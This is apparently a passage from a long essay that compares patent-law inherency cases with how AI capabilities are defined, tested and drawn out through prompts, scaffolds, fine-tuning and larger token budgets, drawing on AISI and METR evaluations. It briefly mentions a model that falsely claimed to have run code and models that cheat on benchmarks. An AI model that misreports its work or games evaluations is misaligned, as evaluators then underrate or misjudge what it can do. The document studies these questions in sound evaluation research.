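*Rapoport v. Dement* (2001) concerned buspirone, a drug already prescribed for anxiety. A later applicant claimed its use against sleep apnoea, in which people repeatedly stop breathing at night. The Federal Circuit held that the earlier use did not anticipate the claim. Burk and Lemley explain that, unlike sprout eaters, people with apnoea had not already been benefiting without knowing it. This is probably right in general, but some of the anxious patients must have had apnoea too, and it's hard to be sure the drug never helped them. Burk and Lemley also mention a firmer ground, that nothing published earlier had suggested giving the drug to apnoea patients.

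*Schering* itself fits the theory awkwardly. By February 1983, the cut-off date for anything that could count against the DCL patent, Schering had tested loratadine only in secret, so the public had not benefited from DCL. The Federal Circuit said this was irrelevant because the 1981 patent had taught people how to give the drug to patients. Burk and Lemley can reply that the published instructions made the benefit available. That seems fair, but it stretches "benefit" to include something the public had not received.

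### The case for requiring recognition

Newman (2003) dissented from the Federal Circuit's refusal to rehear *Schering Corp. v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, arguing that the court had abandoned its own precedents. In 1991 it had required that a feature missing from the earlier description be necessarily present in the thing described, and that skilled people would recognise it there. She distinguished a new property of a known product, which can support at most a patent on a method of using that product, from a product that nobody knew existed. DCL was an unknown product, and in her view it did not become unpatentable "simply because it existed before it was discovered". She agreed that the generic companies should win, but only because they were doing what the expired patent had taught.

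Her colleague Alan Lourie took a narrower position. He accepted that once people were actually using a drug in public, its metabolites were in public use too, but he objected to treating a few standard sentences about dosage as instructions for making a compound the patent never mentioned.

De La Rosa argues in *A Hard Pill to Swallow* that the ruling essentially rules out patents on metabolites and may discourage companies from developing them. The court had tried to limit this effect by saying that a company could still claim a metabolite in pure and isolated form, or a method of giving it to patients. Schering's own patent also contained claims to pharmaceutical compositions and treatments that the ruling did not affect.

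Newman's view has not prevailed. In 2002, one panel relied on lack of knowledge in a case about mice bred to carry a human gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. The full court vacated that opinion, and the panel then decided the case without mentioning inherency. In 2004, in *Toro v. Deere*, the Federal Circuit repeated that a necessary feature counts even if nobody knew of it at the time. But Newman's distinction between a thing and a use of it is still good law, and it matters a great deal for AI models.

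### What "necessarily present" requires

The courts have dropped the requirement that anyone recognized the property, but they still strictly require that it was present. Burgy and Lewis (2024), in *Inherency Remains High Bar to Meet*, a note from the law firm Finnegan, quote the standard that inherency "may not be established by probabilities or possibilities". The property has to be the natural result of following what the earlier source described, not just a possible result.

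Two patent cases about inherent properties had opposite outcomes. In *Arbutus v. ModernaTX* (2023), the claim required a composition with a certain physical form, and the Federal Circuit agreed that anyone who followed an earlier document's instructions would naturally get it. In *SNF v. Chevron* (2024), the claim covered a way of preparing a polymer solution that would pass through a fine filter at a certain rate. SNF's experts prepared a solution from an earlier publication and reported that it met the required rate. But one of them had modified the published procedure, and without the modification the solution did not meet that rate. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board ruled that SNF had failed to prove inherency. SNF appealed that June.

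Some decisions go further and require that the earlier process always produce the property. Burk and Lemley think this overstates the rule. They say a court needs to be certain that the property was present, even if only some of the time. The shipment from Australia supports them, since only part of it was Form IV. If a model succeeds at a task once in thirty tries, the ability was never inherent under the stricter version, but under Burk and Lemley's a single confirmed success is some evidence that it was.

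### Back to the developer

The developer in the running case resembles Chen in what it knew. It made the weights, and if they contained the ability, it made that too without recognising it. After the researcher's success, the developer cannot claim to have known all along what its model could do. Its position is if anything weaker than Chen's, because Chen's application merely omitted the second compound, while the developer announced that the ability did not exist.

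*Mycogen* suggests how the answer could change. Suppose the developer's records show that an engineer watched the model trace a memory error to its source during testing and wrote that this was the hard part of finding a flaw. The developer would have some trouble denying that it had recognised the ability, even if its staff called it something else. An unread log of the same success would not count as recognition in this sense.

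The other half of the asymmetry applies to later statements. Suppose the developer releases a second model and advertises it as its first that can find serious flaws in unfamiliar software. The researcher could answer that the first model already could. The developer's ignorance would be no defence, because the advertisement is about what the models can do, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone had tested the first one properly. This argument concerns only whether the advertisement is true. In patent law, an unnoticed property can stop someone from getting a patent, but nobody pays damages for having overlooked it. And if Burk and Lemley are right that public benefit justifies the rule, that justification applies poorly to an ability that a criminal may be the first to use.

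All this assumes that the ability was present at release, which the developer would dispute. The model failed the developer's tests and succeeded only after the researcher added a scaffold. The developer would compare this to *SNF v. Chevron*, where an expert got the desired result only after changing the procedure.

The researcher would probably cite *Schering*. For the purposes of that case, a loratadine tablet contains no DCL, which forms only when a person digests the tablet. The court still treated DCL as inherent because the patent taught people to swallow the tablet. So an ability can depend on something outside the model and still be inherent in using the model as its maker intended.

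The developer's own instructions therefore matter. If it sells the model as an agent that writes and runs code for hours at a time, a scaffold with a notebook and a way of running programs looks like an ordinary condition of use, as digestion is for a drug, and the case for inherency is fairly good. If it offers only a chat window, and the researcher spent months building specialised software that nobody had thought of, the ability is not a natural result of anything the developer described. A scaffold that supplied hints about the particular flaws would weaken the researcher's case further, since the result might owe little to the model.

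Patent law also allows a compromise. In *Titanium Metals v. Banner* (1985), the applicants had found that an alloy resisted corrosion in hot brine. They could not patent the alloy because an earlier publication had disclosed one within the range they claimed, even though it did not mention corrosion. But a person who discovers a new use for an old material may still patent the method of using it. Similarly, one could say that the weights always had a tendency to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and that the researcher discovered how to use that tendency to find flaws. On this view, the ability to find flaws with the scaffold is much like buspirone's use for apnoea. It is more like the sprouts if customers were already running the model in similar scaffolds for other work, and it had been finding flaws that they did not look at.

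The danger is treating anything a product could be adapted to do as something it already did. Burk and Lemley criticise *In re Schreiber* (1997) for this. The Federal Circuit held that a cone-shaped oil dispenser anticipated a cone-shaped popcorn dispenser because, as they describe the reasoning, one could resize the first to do the job of the second. Judge Newman dissented because the oil can was the wrong size and nobody was dispensing popcorn with it. With enough changes to the setup around it, almost any capable model could help with almost any task, so under a rule as loose as *Schreiber*'s, every later success would count as an inherent property of the original model.

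Further training makes this difficulty sharper. If the researcher had fine-tuned the model, the result would be a different set of weights, and the new ability would be hard to call a natural result of using the old ones as instructed. Yet under *Schering*, a company could still patent isolated DCL, even though the compound was already in the blood of everyone who took loratadine. A fine-tuned model might likewise be new and still owe its ability to something in the original. Chemists could find out whether DCL was present by measuring it in patients. Researchers have no equally dependable measurement for an ability that appears only after training, and they disagree about whether the training revealed the ability or created it.

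## What it means for a model to have a capability

Whether training revealed an ability or created one depends partly on what an ability is. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that anyone who treats a test score as evidence of a capability relies on a theory of what a capability is, usually without stating it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to state such a theory.

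They argue that asking a model one question under one set of conditions is a bad way to test whether it has an ability. Under this test, the model has the ability if it answers correctly and lacks it if it doesn't. They explain the problem using the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

### What a single test gets wrong

An ability requires reliable success over a range of questions. Kevin could guess right about one vase by luck. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a working attack on a bank, but nobody would say that it can attack banks.

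How reliably a model must succeed at a task to count as having a capability is a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks where a model's chance of success is practically zero from tasks where it exceeds some chosen level, with an uncertain region in between. The ChatGPT agent that solved a hacking exercise once in thirty tries would probably belong in that region. Harding and Sharadin add that for some harmful abilities, any success may be a concern. Hacking is a plausible example, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

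A model may fail a test despite having the capability being tested. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) notes that a student who cheats passes without competence, while an anxious student may fail despite having it. For models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions tests of whether a model can follow a story in which a character believes something false. On such a test, a model that can't reply in the required format may still assign the right probabilities to the possible answers.

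One could fix both problems by saying that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think most people in machine learning assume it. By this standard, UNIFORM lacks the capability, and Kevin has it because he succeeds when the lights are on.

They object that reliable success can still be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised the label of every vase in the test, or he might be sorting them by wear, which works only because the forgeries happen to be shabbier. Their real-world example is BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed.

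This objection is less serious than it looks. A defender of the orthodox analysis could reply that BERT was never reliable over the right range of sentences. Harding and Sharadin also accept that if Kevin had a trick that worked on every vase, he could detect forgeries. Their proposal is more useful for deciding which failures to ignore.

### Testing whether a model "tries"

Their proposal adds a condition. A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds in doing X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. For short, they say that a model producing such output "tries" to do X, without claiming that it has intentions.

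A tester can measure whether a model is trying to add by changing the input and watching the output. If it is trying, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 + 34 with 24 + 34, and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If a user tells the model to reply 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the reply is correct, but the model was not trying to add, because it would still reply 57 if the numbers changed. A model can also pass this test while getting its sums wrong, so the account allows for a model that tries and fails.

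A full evaluation uses many questions and several sets of conditions. The tester discards every output that wasn't an attempt and measures how often the rest succeed. For software flaws, the tester could check that the model's answer changes when a flaw is moved to a different function, as it should, and stays the same when a few variables are renamed. The developer in the running case would have to check how many of its failed tests were attempts. If the model mostly refused, or summarised the program instead of looking for flaws, the developer learned very little about the model's ability to find them. If only a handful of attempts remain, Harding and Sharadin would be wary of any conclusion.

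They acknowledge that this test has limits. It can't separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, such as understanding a language and tracking which words tend to go together. *The Philosophy of Language Models* traces the argument about that distinction to deep disagreements about language and cognition, which a developer doesn't need to settle to report on software flaws. The test is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters, so there is almost nothing irrelevant to vary.

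A more awkward case for definitions based on trying is a model trained so well against hate speech that it never tries to produce any. It may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Philosophers call this the Lehrer–Chisholm objection, and Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, offers a new explanation of why it is so powerful. Harding and Sharadin suggest repairing the definition by requiring that the model have some practically available action that would lead to the result if the model tried it. For a text model, they measure availability by how probable such an output is.

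The repair deals with the philosophical example, but it makes ability depend on how likely the model is to try. For a safety tester, the more pressing worry is that a little further training might make an attempt likely again.

The definition and the procedure also do not match. By the definition, a model has an ability if at least one set of conditions brings it out. The procedure tries several sets of conditions and concludes that the ability is absent if none works, but no finite number of failures can prove that. A developer needs a narrower definition for its public statements, and the natural one is that a capability is something a model can do reliably, and not by coincidence, under stated conditions. Harding and Sharadin allow for this when they discuss abilities specific to a deployment, where the developer fixes some conditions and only the user's prompts vary.

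*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses their definition, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as an underlying property that a system can have more or less of, and that explains and predicts its success across tasks. Testers can estimate it from how a model's success rate changes as tasks become more demanding. This approach suits the running case rather well, because "serious flaws in unfamiliar software" includes both easy and very hard ones. A developer that reported the difficulty at which its model began to fail would be making a prediction about programs it hadn't tested, and others could check that prediction.

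Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the dispositions of objects, such as the fragility of a glass, from the abilities of agents. Harding and Sharadin assume that today's models are not agents but still borrow from theories of human ability. They think this is harmless because people already talk about what objects can do, for instance when they say warm air can hold more moisture.

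### Where the model ends

Whether a model had an ability before anyone built the scaffold depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights, which together compute a function that assigns a score to every possible next token, given a list of tokens. They treat everything else as a background condition, like the lighting in Kevin's room. That includes the software that splits text into tokens and the rule for choosing a token from the scores.

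They admit that this is largely a convention, but offer a principle for choosing: a feature belongs to the model to the extent that every evaluation holds it fixed. On this view, the researcher's scaffold is a background condition, because the developer tested the same weights without it. If the model succeeded reliably and was trying, it had the ability on the day of release.

A developer could argue that a capability shown only with complex scaffolding belongs to a different model. Harding and Sharadin say that when scaffolding becomes especially complex, for instance by chaining many calls to a model together, it seems right to treat it as a change to the architecture that creates a new model. They present this as a consequence of their principle, but it doesn't obviously follow. Testers can swap a complicated scaffold in and out, while a company may never remove a one-line instruction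 from its chatbot. Whether the scaffolding stays in place seems a better guide than how complex it is, because that depends on how people test and use the system and not on someone's judgment of how much complexity is too much.

The system and the model inside it can also have different abilities. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the system would lack the harmful ability, but the model would still have it. That difference would matter a great deal if somebody stole the weights, because they could run the model without the filter.

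What a model can do is also different from what a person can do with it. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers could create it by using the model. Perhaps the model explains each step and they put the pieces together. The reverse is also possible, if a model finds flaws only when run in a scaffold that beginners couldn't build. When Niels Provos guided a model by hand through demonstrating a flaw, he showed, strictly speaking, what he could do with that model. The claim that a model "cannot find serious flaws" is about the model, but a developer that says its model "could not help anyone carry out a cyberattack" is making a broader claim about every possible user, and would need evidence about people as well as models to support it.

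### Measuring how much somebody added

Fine-tuning raises a harder problem because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin think it always produces a new model, since they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and any other training that starts from existing weights. The new model's success therefore doesn't strictly prove anything about the old one. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, they count the success as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability.

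*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a simpler distinction. An ability is latent if prompting the model or steering its internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. But a prompt may also teach, as the multiplication example from Anwar and colleagues suggests, and some training adds very little. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and so few parameters are unlikely to have contained the skill.

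*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common unit, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, examples to train on, or new weights to attach to the model, so all three can be measured on the same scale. With a program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of text, one model scored 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without such help, the models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

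With random weights, the network's best score on the same problems was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pre-training. This is good evidence that the short programs used something in the trained weights.

Nobody can compute the true shortest program, so these lengths are only upper limits. A short program proves that the model needed little added information to show the ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The measure also ignores the work of finding the program. Somebody might spend a lot of money searching for a short prompt. That expense doesn't affect whether the ability was in the weights, but it does affect how soon a criminal is likely to discover it, at least until somebody publishes the prompt. Above all, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled program length that separates revealing an ability from creating one.

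Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures distance through prompts alone. A soft prompt consists of artificial tokens, each a list of numbers that an algorithm adjusts to get the best performance out of the model while leaving the weights unchanged. Nordby defines the conditional distance as

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

where M is the model, D is the data for the task, n is the number of soft tokens, L is the model's error after the algorithm has adjusted them, and T is the error the tester will accept. If one token is enough, the behaviour comes naturally to the model. If no number is enough, prompts may be unable to produce it at all. The tasks had no obvious value for T, so Nordby mostly looked for the point where extra tokens stopped helping.

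It took at most four soft tokens to get a model to repeat a single token. On chess, the smallest model kept improving up to about 512 soft tokens, and even the best-scoring model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suspects that these models had no significant chess ability, only "bits and pieces of machinery" that a long prompt could repurpose to imitate the look of a chess record. This seems right, and it shows a weakness in the measure. Hundreds of soft tokens contain many adjustable numbers, so a long soft prompt may be teaching the model as well as drawing out what it can already do. The models were also tiny by current standards, and most training runs stopped before performance had settled.

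Without a natural cut-off, comparing behaviours may be the best anyone can do. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training only a fraction of the available parameters and then checking which behaviours a model picks up. An earlier search had found prompts that led one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the model reached 64% of its full-training score for false claims and 0% for the other two behaviours, a difference that did not show when they trained all of the parameters.

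These are tendencies, not abilities, since the model could presumably write an angry sentence all along. But the method could also apply to abilities if one asked whether a model needs much less training than a comparable model, rather than whether the amount of training is small.

### Some hard cases

If UNIFORM runs in a scaffold that allows unlimited attempts and checks each one, it will eventually solve any problem with a short answer, because the checker rejects everything wrong. The random model needs no training data, optimisation or hints to do this, so all those measures would wrongly suggest that it had the ability from the start. This matters for software flaws because a crash can serve as the check, and security testers already find some flaws by feeding programs random input. The researcher in the running case could test for this problem by putting a much weaker model in the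 same scaffold with the same number of attempts. If the weaker model did equally well, the results would be due to the scaffold.

Memorised answers are easier to detect, at least in principle. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. New questions of the same kind would show whether it could do more than recite answers. But memorised answers can be enough in practice. Harding and Sharadin imagine that Kevin works for an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has seen before, and he does the job perfectly well. A model that only remembers published software flaws can't find new ones, but it could still help a criminal break into the computers of a hospital that hasn't kept its software up to date.

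A calculator in the scaffold is a harder case for their account. With it, the model adds large numbers reliably, and its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes the test for trying. Taken literally, the account then implies that the weights can add, though they may only be able to recognise an addition problem and pass it to the calculator. Asking whether the added material contained the answer doesn't help much either, because a calculator contains no particular answer but can compute any of them.

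Vergara-Browne and colleagues handle this better by defining the information a model contains about a task as the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest one that does it with the model. A very short program can add two numbers without a model, so the model contributes almost nothing to that task. Solving problems written in ordinary English would take an enormously long program without a model, even if the program could use a calculator, so the model contributes a lot. They can't measure the length without the model for most tasks, but it is still useful to ask how far a scaffold would get on its own.

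Testers can also tamper with the help a model receives. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a model's performance on a task when researchers give it correct results for the earlier steps and when they give it corrupted ones. Testers could do the same with the calculator by making it return wrong sums. If the model repeated them, it wasn't doing any arithmetic.

When a task has many separate parts, there is a decent argument that training revealed the ability in a model that succeeds after ten examples and created it in a model that needs ten million. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) compares such a task to collecting a set of coupons. If a learner must see every one of 1,000 concepts, and each example shows one at random, it will need about 7,500 examples on average. A model that masters all 1,000 after ten examples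 must have had most of them already.

But the number of examples can mislead in both directions. Ten examples might be the answers to a ten-question test, and most of the ten million might be repetitions from which the model learned nothing. Donoway and colleagues therefore count the information that a model absorbs. During training, they record how badly the model predicts each correct answer just before it learns from it, measured in bits, and add up the results. They then subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

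excess description length = total error during training − (number of examples × average error on new examples)

A model trained on random answers may memorise them all and still score zero, because nothing it learned helps with new questions. If the model already has an ability, the total is small and each further example contributes less than the one before. If it is learning something new, each example may at first contribute more than the one before, as the parts of the skill combine. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level.

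Donoway and colleagues also report an experiment that supports this reading. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, the information it needed to learn a related task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The measure has weaknesses, since the result depends on the training method, learning the format of an answer can look like learning the skill, and the theory doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Still, a developer arguing that somebody else's fine-tuning had created a dangerous ability would do better to measure the information the model absorbed than to count the training examples.

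## Abilities that appear with better prompts, scaffolding and more computation

The researcher in the running case changed no weights, so further training can't explain how the model became able to find software flaws. A case like this is also easier to study than one involving training, because testers can run the same weights in two ways on the same tasks and compare the scores. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score the same model gets when testers make a stronger effort. The typical size of this gap on different kinds of task affects what the developer should have expected when its model found nothing.

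### Better prompts, up to a point

In the best-known early example, from 2022, researchers found that language models solved many more reasoning problems when the prompt led them to write out the intermediate steps (Khan, 2025, *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*). At first they did this by including worked examples in the prompt. Another group then found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was enough without any examples.

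Khan tested the same idea on newer OpenAI models, using mathematical word problems written for schoolchildren. Given only the question, gpt-4o-mini solved 86 out of 100, and it solved 91 when asked to work step by step. With a longer prompt that told it to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge, it solved 93. The stronger gpt-4o scored 88, 93 and 97 with the same three prompts.

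GPT-5 did worse with the longer prompt. It answered 96.36% of 1,317 problems correctly with the simple step-by-step request and 94.00% with the elaborate rules, a difference of about 31 problems. Khan thinks the rules stopped weaker models from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 read questions too literally. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Khan asked each question only once per prompt, and the model identifier given is dated ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it isn't clear which version Khan tested.

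Khan's result means that testers can't assume the most elaborate prompt is the best one, though a bad prompt doesn't remove an ability. A developer that reuses prompts it carefully tuned for last year's model may understate what this year's model can do.

Gains like these are hard to compare across tests. To put them in a common unit, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement as each technique in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. They based these estimates on other researchers' published results rather than new experiments. Some of the techniques involve fine-tuning, so not all of the gains came from models with unchanged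 weights.

More inference compute can partly make up for less training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much compute as another needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to match it. But performance eventually levels off as inference compute increases, and models with more training score higher at any given inference budget.

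### How long the model is allowed to work

Testers have to stop a model at some point, and many stop it early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when the model can run for longer. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The researchers tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026 on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout. Each attempt had a limit of between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model summarized its earlier work and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been received. The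 researchers ran every task five times under each condition. They also reused AISI's data on hacking exercises, which brought the number of models to twelve.

The gains over the budgets that testers usually allow varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
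| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages combine very different results from different models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because testers already allow a lot of computation there, so they don't show that computation is unimportant for such tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The size of the elicitation gap depends on how much computation the original test allowed.

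HealthBench is an exception, because models given about 600 times the usual budget gained almost nothing on it. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. A model giving medical advice in a conversation can't test its answers in this way. McFadyen and colleagues add that a flat result might be due to their set-up, and that a different scaffold could still produce larger gains.

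Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, including HealthBench, but the researchers scored each attempt by its best answer. On HealthBench the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would have benefited less. Feedback also made a big difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't. People with real questions of that kind rarely have such feedback, but people looking for software flaws often do, because a crash or a successful break-in shows that the attack worked.

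For this reason the hacking results are the most relevant to the running case. AISI had given ten models 71 short exercises and up to 50 million tokens for each. To decide whether a model had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply its score was still rising when it reached the limit:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The result is how many percentage points a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the trend continued. They counted anything below one point as levelling off, an arbitrary but fairly strict threshold. None of the ten models had levelled off. When a model's score is still rising at the end of a test, AISI treats that score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

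A fixed token limit also distorts results by cutting off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens a model used to complete a task rose with the time a skilled person would need for it. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. The Last Ones, an AISI exercise that simulates an attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

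AISI used to allow models 2.5 million tokens on its short exercises, and warned at the time that this might understate what they could do. It later estimated the longest tasks each model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Tests with the old limit would have missed some of what these models could do.

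A single run with a larger token budget is not especially expensive. AISI paid about $10 on average for each run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60, though the total adds up over many tasks and repeats. Still, if the developer in the running case stopped its model after a few hundred thousand tokens, it did so even though longer runs are known to help in that field and each one costs little.

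### Different scaffolds for the same model

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) directly compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require a model to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The study used 139 questions at two levels of difficulty and five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three attempts planned at each question for every combination of model and scaffold. It completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

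In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In another, it plays three roles in turn: a planner that splits up the task, an actor that carries out the pieces, and a rater that reviews progress. In the last, it writes a complete plan without using tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simplest scaffold and 84% with the three roles. This 28-point gap is the largest in the experiment, but planning probably doesn't account for all of it. The gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The scaffolds also had different tools. The simplest had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. In Starace's statistical analysis, the two planning scaffolds, which shared the same tools, helped Opus by nearly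 the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that the software around a model matters a good deal, but not how much of the difference came from the planning and how much from the tools. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have increased the benefit of a planning scaffold.

The strongest of Anthropic's models gained the most on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. It would therefore be risky for a developer to assume that the gap will close as models improve.

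No scaffold was best for every model. The scaffold that had the model write a full plan first gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro its best result on the harder questions, 86%, and the cheapest correct answers in the study. With the same scaffold, Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 22.6% on the easier questions, about 23 points below its best. The choice of scaffold never changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by more than about 6 points.

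People usually write scaffolds, but models can write them too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models build scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The questions came from four tests of whether a model can work out what characters in a story believe and want. Each builder received 195 questions with answers to practise on, and could write any software around the weaker model. The researchers then tested each finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

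Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49%. With scaffolds, it averaged 76% over 57 runs, all of which beat the original score, and the best run reached 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold.

Not all of this improvement is evidence of ability that the small model already had. Just over half of the scaffolds contained ordinary code that worked out some of the answers by fixed rules. On one of the four tests, BigToM, the builders discovered that the questions followed a pattern simple enough for rules to exploit, and the best builder's scaffolds scored 100%. That score is weak evidence about the small model, since the scaffold might have done nearly as well without it. On another test, MuMA-ToM, the scaffolds almost always left the answer to the model, and the best builder still raised the model's score from 47% to 88%, which is much better evidence of an ability that a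 bare question had failed to bring out.

When GPT-5.4-mini built scaffolds for itself, without help from a stronger model, its average still rose from 49% to 68%. In this experiment, the model, some practice questions and a chance to revise were enough to produce the gain. That weakens an argument the developer in the running case might make, that the researcher supplied an insight its own staff could not have had.

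Qian and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash. It gained less, rising from 76% to 87% on average. Its scores fell slightly on two of the four tests, where it had already done well without help. This is slightly at odds with Starace's finding about Opus. The difference may simply be that Gemini-3.5-flash had little room to improve on those two tests, whereas Opus with its simplest scaffold still failed almost half of GAIA's harder questions.

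Scaffolds seem to matter less for tests of whether a model behaves safely. Starace describes a 2026 study by David Gringras that covered six leading models in four configurations, with 62,808 observations. The scaffold had only small effects when the question format was held constant, probably because such tests mostly measure what a model is willing to say. A notebook and a web browser help a model do difficult work, but they have no obvious effect on whether it refuses a request. The result does not imply that scaffolds have little effect on what a model can do.

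### Why METR's time horizons are lower bounds

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of what AI models can do, the 50% time horizon. Researchers at METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5 before its release, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

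A model with a given time horizon can't necessarily do half of all tasks that take a person that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

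Time horizons have grown quickly enough to become difficult to measure with METR's own tests. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

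METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix any obvious problems. They then run the model six times on each of the real tasks, up to a limit on tokens and time. The measured horizon is a minimum because someone with a better scaffold or a bigger budget of tokens and time might get more out of the same weights, and could still use the original set-up if not. According to Starace, the paper that introduced the measure says that good elicitation can make a very large difference, and treats its own numbers as reasonable lower bounds. METR had spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning the scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others.

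METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, which should reduce the distortion that AISI found. It also looks for runs in which a model cheated, which matters just as much because a score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the successes are genuine.

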